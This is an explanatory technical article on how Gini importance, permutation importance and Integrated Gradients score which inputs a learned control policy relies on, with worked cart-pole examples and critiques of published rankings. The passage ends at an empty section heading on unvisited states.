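# Gini importance, permutation importance and Integrated Gradients for explaining which inputs a control policy uses

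## What does it mean to say that a control policy uses an input?

Gini importance, permutation importance and Integrated Gradients are methods for scoring how much each input contributes to a machine-learning model's output. Engineers use these scores to find out which measurements a learned controller's decisions depend on, for instance when it steers a bicycle or runs a factory's air compressors. Gini importance works on decision trees, Integrated Gradients on neural networks, and permutation importance on any model. Each method ranks the inputs, but the rankings may differ, partly because "the controller uses this input" can mean several different things.

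### The cart-pole task

Cart-pole is a standard small test in which a controller must keep a pole upright on a hinge on top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a track. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of a widely used version, lists four inputs: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity (how fast it is turning). The two actions are a left push and a right push, both of fixed force. The policy, or controller, is the function that maps the current inputs to one of these actions. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12°, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The return is the total reward over the episode, so a perfect controller has a return of 500.

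The task runs in a closed loop, in which each push moves the cart and the pole, and their new positions and speeds become the next inputs. Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?* gives the physical constants, including a push of 10 newtons, a cart of 1 kg, a pole of 0.1 kg and 50 steps a second. A policy's visited states are the input vectors that engineers record while it runs. A good policy keeps the pole near the vertical, so most of its visited states are near-vertical and the sample is quite different from a poor policy's. An importance score averaged over visited states is therefore based on data that the policy helped to create.

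### Networks, trees and imitations

A neural-network policy multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up, passes the sums through a curved function and repeats this for a few layers. The last layer gives each action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) used two layers of 64 units, or about 4,600 adjustable numbers for cart-pole. The gradient of an action's score is a list of slopes, one per input. Each slope is how fast the score rises when that input grows slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient describes only one point, so a large change in an input may have a different effect.

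A decision tree is a branching series of threshold comparisons ("is the pole's angle below zero?") that ends in leaves, each holding an action. Vos and Verwer found that four leaves are enough for near-optimal return on cart-pole. The cart-pole tree they print tests only the pole's angle and the direction in which it is turning. It does not use the cart's position or velocity. With up to 16 leaves, their trees averaged a return of 493.75 over three training runs. The better of their two kinds of neural network averaged 492.62, a difference well within the error bars.

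A random forest combines the outputs of many trees by voting or averaging, with each tree grown on a different random resample of the data. A surrogate tree is a tree or forest that imitates another policy. Engineers run the original policy, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fit the surrogate to those pairs. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) did this for a cart-pole network with 38,531 parameters, using data from 750 episodes. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the surrogate reproduces the original's actions. Forests tend to imitate the original better than single trees do, but they are harder to read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reports this pattern in work on a car-racing simulator.

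### Four claims about one rule

A controller short enough to check by hand shows how far the meanings of "uses" can part. Niroula, in *cart pole*, gives a hand-written rule that takes all four inputs. It estimates where the cart and the tip of the pole will be 0.027 seconds ahead, and pushes left if the tip will be to the left of the cart, otherwise right. With *x* and *v* for the cart's position and velocity, and *θ* and *ω* for the pole's angle and angular velocity, the comparison is between

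*x* + 0.027*v* + sin(*θ* + 0.027*ω*)  and  *x* + 0.027*v*.

The cart's terms appear on both sides and cancel, so the policy pushes right if *θ* + 0.027*ω* is zero or more and left if it is negative.

The equations of motion in Algorithms Books' *cart pole*, with Imperial's constants, give the first eight steps starting from rest with the pole exactly upright. Positive numbers indicate the rightward direction.

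| Step | Cart velocity (m/s) | Pole angle (°) | Angular velocity (rad/s) | Push | Push with angular velocity set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.29 | left | right |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.34 | 0.00 | left | left |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.34 | 0.29 | right | left |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.002 | −0.004 | left | left |
| 6 | −0.20 | −0.006 | 0.29 | right | left |
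| 7 | 0.00 | 0.32 | −0.004 | right | right |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.29 | left | right |

"Uses" can mean that the action would change if the input changed and the other inputs stayed the same. At steps 3 and 4 the pole leans left by the same amount, but the pushes differ because the pole is already swinging back by step 4. Angular velocity and angle both pass this test. Position and cart velocity never do, although the code includes them in its calculations. Which inputs matter depends on the policy as well as the task, and other cart-pole controllers use different ones. For example, *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) prints a learned rule and mentions only cart velocity as unused.

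An engineer worried about a broken sensor is making a different claim, that *the return would fall if the input were lost*. Suppose the angular-velocity sensor fails and reads zero. The rule then pushes towards whichever side the pole leans, and keeps pushing until the pole has crossed the vertical at speed. From the same standing start, the equations give swings of roughly 1°, 4°, 7° and 11°, and the pole passes the 12° limit before the sixtieth step. Niroula reports that the rule balances the pole when the sensor works. To make this claim precise, we have to choose what replaces the missing value (zero, the last reading or a random one). The claim also applies only to the existing policy; a new controller trained without the sensor might cope. Researchers often check explanations against this claim. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes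 the usual procedure as removing the inputs an explanation marks as critical and seeing whether performance drops.

Changing an input can change the policy's action without changing the return. At step 1, the slightest tilt to the left would change the push from right to left. But from a perfectly upright start, the two pushes lead to mirror-image trajectories, so the return is the same.

It may also mean that *the input helps an observer predict the action*. A single rightward push from rest adds 0.20 m/s to the cart's velocity and subtracts 0.29 rad/s from the pole's angular velocity, so early in an episode either velocity can be roughly estimated from the other. In the table, the next push is to the left whenever the cart is moving right, and to the right whenever it is moving left. Someone who saw only the cart's velocity would correctly predict the action at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8, even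 though cart velocity cancels out of the rule entirely. This correlation in the data may well weaken once the cart starts to drift, but a method that learns from recorded states and actions can pick it up.

The narrowest claim is that *the input was decisive in this one state*. Angular velocity decided the push at the even-numbered steps of the table but not at the odd ones. If the pole leaned right by 0.1 radians (5.7°), the policy would push left only if the angular velocity were below −3.7 rad/s. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) gives a clearer example, a cart-pole policy built to test a statistical method rather than to balance the pole. It outputs action 1 only if the cart's position is above −0.5 and the pole's angle is below 0.1. The angle therefore determines the action when the cart is at 0 but has no effect when the cart is at −1.

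### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) draws a related distinction between explaining behaviour (the choice of action), outcomes (what the action leads to, chiefly the return) and predictions (estimates of that return). Shapley values come from game theory and divide a total among its contributors, which here are the inputs.

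Their example is a car that follows road signs, each of which shows a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the direction explains the behaviour. But a left turn would have led to the destination by a route of equal length, so the direction contributes nothing to the outcome. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected return there is 9 if the car can read the direction and 4 if it has to turn at random, so the direction contributes to the outcome too. The distance does not affect the steering, but it helps an observer predict how much return is still to come.

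"Prediction" in this scheme always means a forecast of return, not of the action, so it matches none of the four claims above. An input can affect behaviour without helping to predict return. In the paper's game of Tic-Tac-Toe between two perfect players, every position leads to a draw and the expected return is always zero, so no square helps predict it. Yet the opponent's two marks in a row make the player block, and the outcome explanation gives those marks the highest scores.

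Published rankings do not always distinguish inputs that affect the estimated return from inputs that affect the choice of action. *Compositional Q-learning for electrolyte repletion with imbalanced patient sub-populations* (2021) includes a cart-pole variant in which a constant force drags the cart to the left, and scores each input by its effect on the estimated return of an action. Cart position ranked first and the action itself ranked last. The action's low rank is a reason for caution, because an input that raises the estimated return of both pushes equally can score well without affecting which push the policy chooses. The paper takes the ranking as evidence of what its policy relies on, which is plausible given the constant force, but the scores do not establish it.

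Beechey and colleagues also have to define what a policy does when an input is unknown, and their definition matters for the cart-velocity puzzle. They average the policy's actions over the visited states that match the known inputs. Distance and direction then get equal credit for the car's turns, because either one is enough to identify the turn on the roads the car travels. The alternative is to fill in the unknown input with values drawn independently of the others, which guarantees a score of zero for an input the policy ignores. They prefer matching states because independent draws can produce combinations that aren't valid states, and because trained models tend to use every input to some degree, so truly ignored inputs are rare. The second reason seems weaker for small trees. The four-leaf cart-pole tree ignores two of its four inputs, and an engineer would presumably want to know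 that.

### One state or all of them

A local explanation accounts for the choice of action in one situation, and a global explanation describes the policy as a whole (both definitions are from Saulières). Global scores are usually calculated by averaging local scores over visited states. In the table, angular velocity was decisive in four of eight steps. Counting those steps as 1 and the others as 0 gives a global score of 0.5, which matches none of the individual steps. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) reports the same pattern in a learned controller. The bicycle's roll angular velocity was close to zero and had no influence on the steering in most decisions, but it had a relatively high impact in some. Because an average hides this variation, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study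 of industrial air compressors, gives scores for single decisions and whole control sequences as well as the global average.

Positive and negative scores can cancel when they are averaged over states. Beechey and colleagues prove that their behaviour scores average to exactly zero over the visited states for every input, because contributions above and below the policy's average behaviour cancel. The bicycle study avoids this by averaging absolute values.

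A global score is also specific to the task on which it was measured. Vos and Verwer's tree for the ordinary task did not use cart position. When they made the pole start hanging down and rewarded the cart for staying near the centre, the first splits of the resulting tree were on cart position.

### Where the three measures stand

Gini importance adds up how much the splits on an input sort the training data of a tree or forest. It comes closest to the claim about prediction. A high score means the input helped the tree tell the recorded actions apart, though a correlated input such as cart velocity can get some of that credit. *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression* (2024) ranks the inputs of a cart-pole tree ensemble by importance, with the pole's angle and angular velocity above the two cart inputs. This ranking fits the physics but does not by itself show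 what would happen if a sensor failed.

Permutation importance shuffles one input's values across the data and measures the change in a chosen score. The score determines what the result means. If the score is agreement with the policy's original actions, the result shows whether the action would change, averaged over the visited states. The result shows whether the return would fall if the score is instead the return from running the policy in closed loop on the scrambled input.

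Integrated Gradients adds up a network's gradients along a straight line from a baseline, a reference set of inputs, to the actual inputs. *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the result as how much one input affects the output over that change. This comes closest to the claim that an input was decisive in one state, but the method divides up the difference in output from the baseline, so the same input can get a different score when the baseline is an upright, motionless pole than when it is a pole already falling.

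## How does Gini importance score inputs, and when does it mislead?

Gini importance takes very little computation, because it adds up numbers the tree-learning algorithm has already computed. The algorithm starts with a set of visited states, each with the action the policy took there. It splits the set in two at a threshold on one input, then splits each part again, and so on. At each split, it tries every threshold on every available input and keeps the one that best separates the actions. An input's importance is the total separation its splits achieved.

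### From impurity to a score

Gini impurity measures how mixed the actions in a group of states are. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the different actions, the impurity is

*G* = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

It is 0 when every state in the group has the same action, and 0.5 when two actions are equally common.

Suppose a tree learns from 100 cart-pole states, 50 with a left push and 50 with a right push, so the Gini impurity is 0.5. The first split, on the pole's angular velocity, produces one group with 45 left pushes and 5 right ones, and another with 5 left and 45 right. Each group has an impurity of 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, so the split reduces impurity by 0.32. The second split uses cart position to divide the first group into 40 states that all have left pushes and 10 states with five pushes in each direction. Their impurities are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.10 when weighted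 by group size. This split reduces impurity by 0.08, but only half of the 100 states reach it, so cart position gets 0.04. Angular velocity therefore has 89% of the total importance and cart position has 11%.

The second split gets its 11% of the importance without making the tree more accurate. A tree outputs the most common action in each leaf, so after the first split it already matches 90 of the 100 recorded pushes. After the second it still matches 90, because it must get five of the ten evenly mixed states wrong. Gini importance measures how pure the groups become, which does not always improve the tree's actions.

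For any tree, the score of an input is the sum, over all the nodes *t* that split on it, of

(*n*ₜ / *n*) × [*G*(*t*) − (*n*_L / *n*ₜ) *G*(L) − (*n*_R / *n*ₜ) *G*(R)],

where *n* is the number of training states, *n*ₜ the number that reach the node, and L and R the two groups after the split. A forest's score is the average over its trees. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, give this definition and point out that it is the default importance score for almost every tree model in scikit-learn, a standard Python library.

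When the action is a continuous number, such as a steering torque, the tree uses the variance of the actions in place of *G*, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. For two actions coded as 0 and 1, the variance is exactly half the Gini impurity, so both versions give the same percentage shares. The shares also do not depend on an input's units, because a threshold in degrees separates the same states as the equivalent threshold in radians.

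### Where the score has a clear meaning

*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) covers the case where the output is a sum of separate terms, one per input, plus noise. It proves that the variance version's score for each input approaches the variance of that input's term if the inputs are independent of each other and the trees have plenty of data and limited depth. For example, if a controller's torque is 3*a* + *b*, and *a* and *b* vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the scores approach 9/12 and 1/12, or 90% and 10% of the total. Permutation importance ranks the inputs in the same order under these conditions.

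The variance of a term depends on the data as well as on the controller. If *b* ranged from 0 to 3 instead, the two inputs would score the same, even though the torque formula had not changed. An input that strongly affects the controller's output can therefore get a low score because it hardly varied in the visited states. This matters especially for good controllers, which hold some of their inputs nearly constant.

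Scornet's result does not apply to a choice between separate actions, such as pushing left or right, and it fails when inputs interact. If the output is proportional to the product of two inputs, the tree can split on either one first and fit equally well, but the input it splits on second gets more credit. By Scornet's formulas, the choice of first split moves about 8% of the total score from one input to the other, even though both inputs play the same role in the product. Averaging over many trees evens this out, which is a reason to prefer a forest's scores to a single tree's.

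*Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, by Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, proves that an input scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant, meaning that it adds no information about the output whatever else is known. The result applies to inputs with a limited set of possible values and trees that pick the input for each split at random, and it assumes unlimited data and unlimited trees.

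Ordinary forests compare several candidate inputs at each split and take the best, so the guarantee does not hold for them. Louppe and colleagues showed this with a seven-segment digital display, where the task is to identify a digit from its lit segments. As they raised the number of candidates per split from one to seven, the lower-left segment's score rose from 0.658 to 0.835 and the lower-right segment's fell from 0.221 to 0.120. The data and the total score of 3.321 stayed the same, so a setting of the learning algorithm nearly halved one input's importance. *Null importance* (2026) concludes more generally that Gini importance does not estimate any single property of the data, because it also reflects redundancy among inputs and how the algorithm picks its splits.

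### Inputs with many possible thresholds

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) tested Gini importance on simulated data in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. Each dataset had 120 observations, a two-valued output and five inputs. One input was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. In the first experiment, both output values were equally likely whatever the inputs were, so all five inputs should have scored the same. Over 1,000 runs, the average Gini importance was much higher for the continuous input and the inputs with many categories.

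In the second experiment, the output depended on the two-category input: it was 1 with probability 0.3 in one category and 0.7 in the other. Despite this strong effect, the input's average score was only slightly higher than in the coin-flip experiment, and the uninformative inputs with many categories still scored higher.

This happens because inputs with more distinct values get more attempts at splitting a group. An input with two categories allows only one split, one with four categories allows seven, and a continuous input with 120 different values allows 119. The algorithm keeps the best split, and the best of 119 random splits usually looks better than a single random split. More data does not remove this bias. Zhou and Hooker repeated the coin-flip experiment with 1,000 observations and trees at most five levels deep, and all five useless inputs still got positive scores. They then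 set a continuous output equal to the two-valued input times a coefficient, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient had to exceed 0.6 before the forests ranked that input first.

Gini importance scores most controller inputs on roughly equal terms because they are continuous. The exceptions are on/off signals, such as a valve's state or the output of a foot-contact sensor on a robot. In *Just add noise*, Li and Melikechi (2026) analyzed a simple case where the output is the sum of a continuous input, a two-valued input and random noise, each with a variance of 1. The two inputs are equally strong, but in fully grown trees the continuous input's share of the importance approaches 2/3 and the two-valued input's approaches 1/3. Once a branch has split on the two-valued input, that input is constant below the split, so later splits on the continuous input account for all the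 remaining variation, including the noise. Without noise, their formula gives each input half.

### Credit for noise in deep trees

The algorithm scores each split on the same data it used to choose the split, so no split can have a negative score, and an input's total can only grow as the tree gets deeper. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which every input is irrelevant and the tree grows until its leaves are pure. The tree then memorises the noise, and the inputs' scores add up to the whole variance of the output.

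In the worked example, ten states are enough to cause this. Ten of the 100 states ended in a leaf with five left and five right pushes. Suppose those pushes were random, but the tree keeps splitting on cart velocity until it has separated the left pushes from the right. Cart velocity then gets 10/100 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is more than cart position got from splitting a much larger group. The new shares are 78%, 12% and 10%, with cart velocity in second place even though it predicts nothing.

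Li and colleagues proved that the expected total credit for irrelevant inputs is at most a constant times *d* log(*np*) / *m*, where *d* is the depth of the tree, *n* the number of observations, *p* the number of inputs and *m* the size of the smallest leaf. Leaf size affects this bound the most. They suggest leaves larger than about √*n*, which for 10,000 visited states means more than about 100 states per leaf. Scornet advises against ever reading importance scores from fully grown trees, which are the default in scikit-learn's forests.

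How much this matters for a controller depends on where the recorded actions come from. If the policy always takes the same action in the same state, and the tree receives all of the policy's inputs, the actions contain no such noise. Recordings from training can contain it, because policies often take random actions to explore while they learn.

### Correlated inputs

When two inputs carry much the same information, the algorithm can often use either. For example, the hand-written cart-pole rule uses the pole's angle and angular velocity but ignores cart velocity. In the eight steps in the earlier table, however, the best threshold on cart velocity reduces the impurity by 0.17, the same as the best threshold on angular velocity, while the best threshold on the pole's angle reduces it by only 0.03. A tree trained on these eight steps could therefore split first on cart velocity, which has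 no effect on the policy.

Scornet's analysis shows that Gini importance can divide credit between correlated inputs arbitrarily. In his model, the output is a weighted sum of two positively correlated inputs and a third, independent one. The theory determines the correlated pair's combined score but not each input's share. At a correlation of 0.75, his formulas allow one tree to give the first input 93% of that score and the second 7%, and an equally good tree to do the reverse. The correlated inputs also have an advantage over the independent one, which gets the first split only if its coefficient is more than twice theirs.

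A forest averages over such trees, so two interchangeable inputs tend to get similar scores. This is correct if the policy uses both inputs, but misleading if it uses only one and the other is correlated with it. Averaging can also leave very different scores for inputs that are almost equally informative. Louppe and colleagues describe an input that determines the output perfectly and a second that is a slightly noisy copy of it. If every split compares both, the trees always choose the first, and the copy scores zero, as if it were irrelevant. With random splits, the two scores would be nearly equal.

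The combined score for a group of inputs is more dependable than their individual scores. Scornet proved that this total has a clear meaning if the group is independent of the remaining inputs and does not interact with them. Under those conditions, an engineer can report one figure for two speeds that rise and fall together. The engineer can't reliably tell from the tree's scores which of the two the controller reads.

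### Held-out scores and other repairs

Zhou and Hooker correct the bias by choosing splits on one set of data and scoring them on another. A threshold that sorted the training states by luck will not sort new states, so an uninformative input has an expected score of zero. In a forest, each tree's random resample leaves out about a third of the observations, which can be used for scoring. Li and colleagues also use these left-out observations, but with a different formula that Zhou and Hooker argue reduces the bias without removing it. Successive steps of a control episode have nearly the same state, so holding out whole episodes is probably safer than holding out single steps.

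*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers a correction that takes hardly longer to compute than the standard score. It builds on an earlier idea of adding dummy inputs that resemble the real ones but carry no information, and subtracting the importance they receive. Strobl and colleagues instead recommend a different kind of forest, which chooses the input for each split with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. That forest does not use the Gini criterion, so in effect they replace the score.

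The simplest remedy, from Li and Melikechi, is to add a tiny random number, at most 0.0001 in either direction, to every on/off or categorical input before training. The input then has as many possible thresholds as a continuous one. The noise credit remains, but the two inputs in their example now each get half of it. They also simulated data with 25 continuous and 25 two-valued inputs, of which ten mattered, and calculated the probability that an input that mattered outscored one that didn't. With a linear output, this probability was 0.80 for an ordinary forest, 0.94 with the added noise, and 0.92 with Zhou and Hooker's held-out score.

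When Li and Melikechi correlated each continuous input with a two-valued partner, the same three figures were 0.71, 0.86 and 0.83. The repairs still helped, but they did not make up for the correlation. Held-out data is unlikely to do so, because inputs that are correlated in the training states are usually correlated in the held-out states too.

### Forests that act as controllers

Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues (2024), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control*, trained forests directly as policies instead of training them to imitate a neural network. Upside-down reinforcement learning turns control into a prediction task. From recorded episodes, the model learns to predict the action from the state, the return that followed and the number of steps it took. To run the policy, the user enters a desired return and a number of steps as two extra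 inputs alongside the state, and the model outputs an action.

They compared six kinds of model on three tasks. CartPole had a maximum return of 200. In Acrobot, the policy swings up a two-link pendulum and loses a point for every step. Lunar Lander simulates a spacecraft landing and gives 100 points for a safe landing and deducts 100 for a crash. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the return over 100 test runs. Extra-Trees is a variant of the random forest that chooses its splits more randomly.

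| Task | Neural network | Random forest | Extra-Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 199.93 ± 0.26 | 188.25 ± 13.82 | 181.56 ± 31.63 |
| Acrobot | −75.00 ± 15.36 | −100.05 ± 62.80 | −100.00 ± 93.72 |
| Lunar Lander | −157.04 ± 71.26 | −54.74 ± 96.22 | −127.79 ± 49.19 |

The paper concludes that forests can perform just as well as neural networks, which seems generous because the network did better on two of the three tasks and was far more consistent on both. The random forest scored higher on Lunar Lander, but its average score of −55 suggests it often failed to land safely.

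The authors then calculated impurity scores for single states. Ordinary Gini importance gives one number per input for the whole forest, so it has to be adapted for this, and the authors do not specify how they did so. A common approach is to follow a state down the tree and record how the average action changes at each split. In the worked example, a state that ends among the 40 left pushes starts with a 50% share of left pushes, which rises to 90% after the split on angular velocity and to 100% after the split on cart position. Angular velocity therefore contributes +40 points and cart position +10. For a state in the evenly mixed leaf, the contributions are +40 and −40, so cart position counts as much as angular velocity there, although its overall share is 11%. Li and colleagues proved that Gini importance is an average of such contributions, each multiplied by the recorded output. *From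 global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) and *Local MDI+* (2025) develop other scores for single cases.

In all three CartPole states that Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues present, the pole's angular velocity scored highest of the four state inputs, and its lead was largest when the pole was out of balance. Cart position scored high at the very start of the episode, then its score fell. On Acrobot, the angular velocities of the two links had the two highest scores. On Lunar Lander, the craft's height was by far the most important input. Its angle and its speeds of descent and rotation became more important just before landing, and the two sensors that detect whether a leg is touching the ground scored very low throughout.

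These rankings are plausible, but they rest on three printed states per task, and the authors did not test them. They did not scramble or remove an input to see whether the actions or the return changed, or score the neural network's inputs for comparison. The training conditions also make the errors described above more likely. The policy took a random action with a probability of 20% during training, and the forests used scikit-learn's default settings, which grow trees fully and so let them fit that noise. The early importance of cart position could come from the noise or reflect a real feature of the policy.

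The leg sensors' scores are the most doubtful. These sensors are on/off inputs competing with continuous ones, and they read zero until the craft touches the ground, so they would probably score low even if the forest relied on them at touchdown. To find out whether it does, one could hold both sensors at zero during a landing and check whether the engines fire differently.

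## How does permutation importance score inputs, and when does it mislead?

Permutation importance doesn't require any knowledge of the controller's internals, so it works on a neural network as readily as on a tree. It shuffles the recorded values of one input among the visited states, so that each state gets a reading from some other state. The input keeps its usual range of values but loses its connection with the rest of the state. If the controller's score gets much worse, the controller was relying on that input.

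### From a shuffle to a score

Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, testing each tree on the observations it had not learned from. Nothing in the procedure depends on trees, and scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives the general version. The user computes the model's score *s* on the data, shuffles input *j* a number of times *K*, and computes the score again after each shuffle. The importance of the input is the average drop:

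*i*ⱼ = *s* − (*s*₁ⱼ + *s*₂ⱼ + … + *s*_Kⱼ) / *K*.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines permutation importance for any fixed model and replaces the random shuffle with every possible swap. Each of the *n* states takes the input's value from each of the *n* − 1 others in turn. The score is the error after swapping divided by the error before, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the error doubles. This ratio is undefined when the original error is zero, as it always is when the score measures agreement with the controller's own actions, so the difference between the two errors is the safer choice for controllers.

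The eight cart-pole steps in the first table are few enough to try all 56 swaps. Swapping the pole's angular velocity changes the push in 32 of them (57%), and swapping its angle changes the push in 16 (29%). Swapping the cart's position or velocity never changes it. A tree trained on the same eight steps could not tell cart velocity from angular velocity, but permutation importance runs the rule itself, in which cart velocity cancels out. A random shuffle would give averages of 50% for angular velocity and 25% for angle, because each state has a one-in-eight chance of getting its own value back. With thousands of states, this difference becomes negligible.

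### Four possible scores for a controller

The obvious way to score a model that predicts house prices is to compare its predictions with the true prices. A controller usually has no list of correct actions to compare against, so the engineer has to choose a score, and that choice determines in what sense the result shows that the controller "uses" an input.

The simplest score is how much the controller's actions change when one input is shuffled. RLlib, the library for training controllers in the open-source computing framework Ray, includes a tool that calculates this. The tool computes the policy's action in every recorded state with random exploration switched off, shuffles one input, computes the actions again and averages the absolute difference. RLlib groups the tool with its estimators of return, but the calculation does not use rewards.

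The absolute difference treats action labels as quantities. With two actions numbered 0 and 1, it equals the share of states in which the action changed. With four actions numbered 0 to 3, a switch from 0 to 3 counts three times as much as a switch from 0 to 1, even if the numbering is arbitrary. Counting how often the action changes avoids this.

Another option is to measure the error against recorded actions. If the same policy produced the recording without exploring, this gives the same result as before. If it chose between two pushes at random in 20% of steps, every input's score shrinks by a fifth and the ranking stays the same. If the recorded actions came from another source, such as a human driver, the score instead measures how much the input helps the policy match the driver, which is closer to the claim about prediction. This score can be negative. Fisher and colleagues give the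 example of a model that treats an input as positively related to the outcome when the true relation is negative, so scrambling the input improves the predictions.

An engineer who can't run the system could try to estimate the return from logged data. Ray's *Working With Offline Data* describes several estimators that use episodes recorded under one policy to predict how well another would do. In principle, the policy being evaluated can be the one with a scrambled input. One estimator, importance sampling, reweights each recorded episode by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, so the logs must include the probability of each action.

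This works poorly for long episodes. Suppose the recorded policy makes its preferred push 90% of the time, and scrambling an input makes the two pushes equally likely. Each preferred push then multiplies the episode's weight by 0.5/0.9, and each other push multiplies it by 0.5/0.1. A typical episode of 100 steps has 90 preferred pushes and ten others, so its weight is about 10⁻¹⁶. The weights should average 1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on very rare episodes with large weights, which the logs almost certainly lack. Ray also offers a direct method, which trains a second model to predict the return, but any errors in that model carry over into the importance score.

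*A Feature Analysis Tool for Batch RL Datasets* learns a model of the system from logged data, changes inputs inside that model and measures the effect on the predicted rewards. The scores show which inputs matter to the rewards in the dataset, and these may differ from the inputs that a particular policy uses.

The most direct score is the closed-loop return. At each step, the engineer replaces the real reading with a value drawn from the visited states and lets the system respond to the controller's action. This tests whether the return would fall if random readings replaced the input. The test needs a simulator or a system whose failure would be acceptable. It also captures the combined effect of actions over several steps, which the change in action misses. The controller may correct one wrong push at the next step, but a few wrong pushes in a row may bring the pole down.

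### The same rule with different visited states

Suppose a controller's rule is to push right if the velocity is positive and left otherwise. Let *p* be the share of visited states with positive velocity. Shuffling changes the action when a positive velocity replaces a negative one, or the reverse, which happens in a share of states equal to

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.5, shuffling changes the action in 50% of states. If *p* is 0.9, it changes the action in only 18%, even though the rule is the same and velocity is still its only input.

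The formula also limits the score of an on/off input that has the same value in most states. If a lander's leg touches the ground in 2% of visited states, shuffling changes the sensor's reading in about 4% of them, so it can change the action in at most about 4%. A low permutation score for the leg sensors would be no more conclusive than their low Gini score. Shuffling only among states recorded close to the ground, where contact is common, would be more informative.

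*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that, for a linear model scored by its squared error, an input's average importance per state is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. For the torque 3*a* + *b* from the previous section, with both inputs evenly spread between 0 and 1, this gives 1.5 and 0.17, the same 90% and 10% shares as Gini importance. Like Gini importance, permutation importance gives a low score to an input that good control holds nearly constant. If the same linear controller runs on two systems, and the pole stays ten times closer to the vertical in one of them, the angle's score there is a hundred times lower.

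An engineer can compare two controllers more easily by scoring both on the same set of states. Even then, each score measures how much one controller relies on an input, not how much the task requires that input. Fisher and colleagues point out that models with almost the same accuracy can rely on different inputs, and they propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance found among all near-optimal models of a given type. They show how to compute this range for linear and some related models, but describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

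### Repeats and error bars

Shuffling is random, so the score varies from one shuffle to the next. For the velocity rule with 100 visited states, half of them with positive velocity, a single shuffle changes 50% of the actions on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Averaging 30 shuffles cuts the standard deviation to about 0.9 points. With 10,000 states, it is only 0.5 points for a single shuffle. Ray's tool shuffles once by default, and the R package xplainfi shuffles 30 times (*PerturbationImportance*).

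An example in scikit-learn's documentation applies permutation importance to a linear model fitted to medical data on diabetes. Shuffling body-mass index lowers the share of variation that the model explains by an average of 0.176, with a standard deviation of 0.048 over 30 shuffles. The example lists only inputs whose average importance is more than two standard deviations above zero. Four inputs meet this threshold when importance is measured by explained variation, but only three do when it is measured by percentage error. Those three rank in the same order under both scores, but according to the documentation, rankings can differ considerably between scores, especially when one outcome is much more common than the others. This could easily apply to a controller that keeps a valve shut most of the time.

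These error bars reflect only the randomness of the shuffling, not how the score would change with different episodes. For example, if velocity is positive in 50% of the states in one batch of episodes and 70% in another, the velocity rule scores 50% on the first and 42% on the second. Repeating the shuffle on the first batch would not reveal this difference. To estimate this uncertainty, an engineer can compute the score separately for different episodes, or resample whole episodes at random.

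### When redundant inputs all look unimportant

Suppose a controller receives the same speed from three sensors and follows the majority when deciding which way to push. Shuffling one sensor's readings never changes the action, because the other two still agree. All three sensors therefore score zero, although the controller uses nothing else. A scikit-learn example shows a similar effect in a random forest trained on breast-cancer data. The inputs are strongly correlated, so the scores, taken at face value, suggest that no input matters.

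Scikit-learn's documentation suggests sorting correlated inputs into clusters and keeping one input from each, but this requires training a new model. For an existing controller, it is better to shuffle the whole group together, so that each state receives all three speed readings from the same other state. The group then scores 50% if the speed is positive half the time. *Feature Permutation*, from the documentation of Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, describes a setting for this. Captum gives every input in a group the group's full score, so adding up those scores would count the same effect several times.

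Hooker and Mentch point out that the individual scores do not determine the group's score. If a controller's torque is the sum of two inputs, each with variance 1/12 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them, the linear formula gives each input a score of 0.17 alone and the pair a score of 0.63. If the torque is instead the difference between the inputs, as when a controller compares a target with a measurement, the individual scores are still 0.17 but the pair scores only 0.03. Reporting both individual and group scores shows how the controller combines the inputs, which neither shows alone.

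Shuffling inputs in groups is also useful for controllers that receive the last few readings from each sensor. Successive readings are nearly identical, so an engineer testing whether a sensor matters should shuffle its recent readings as a block.

### States the system never visits

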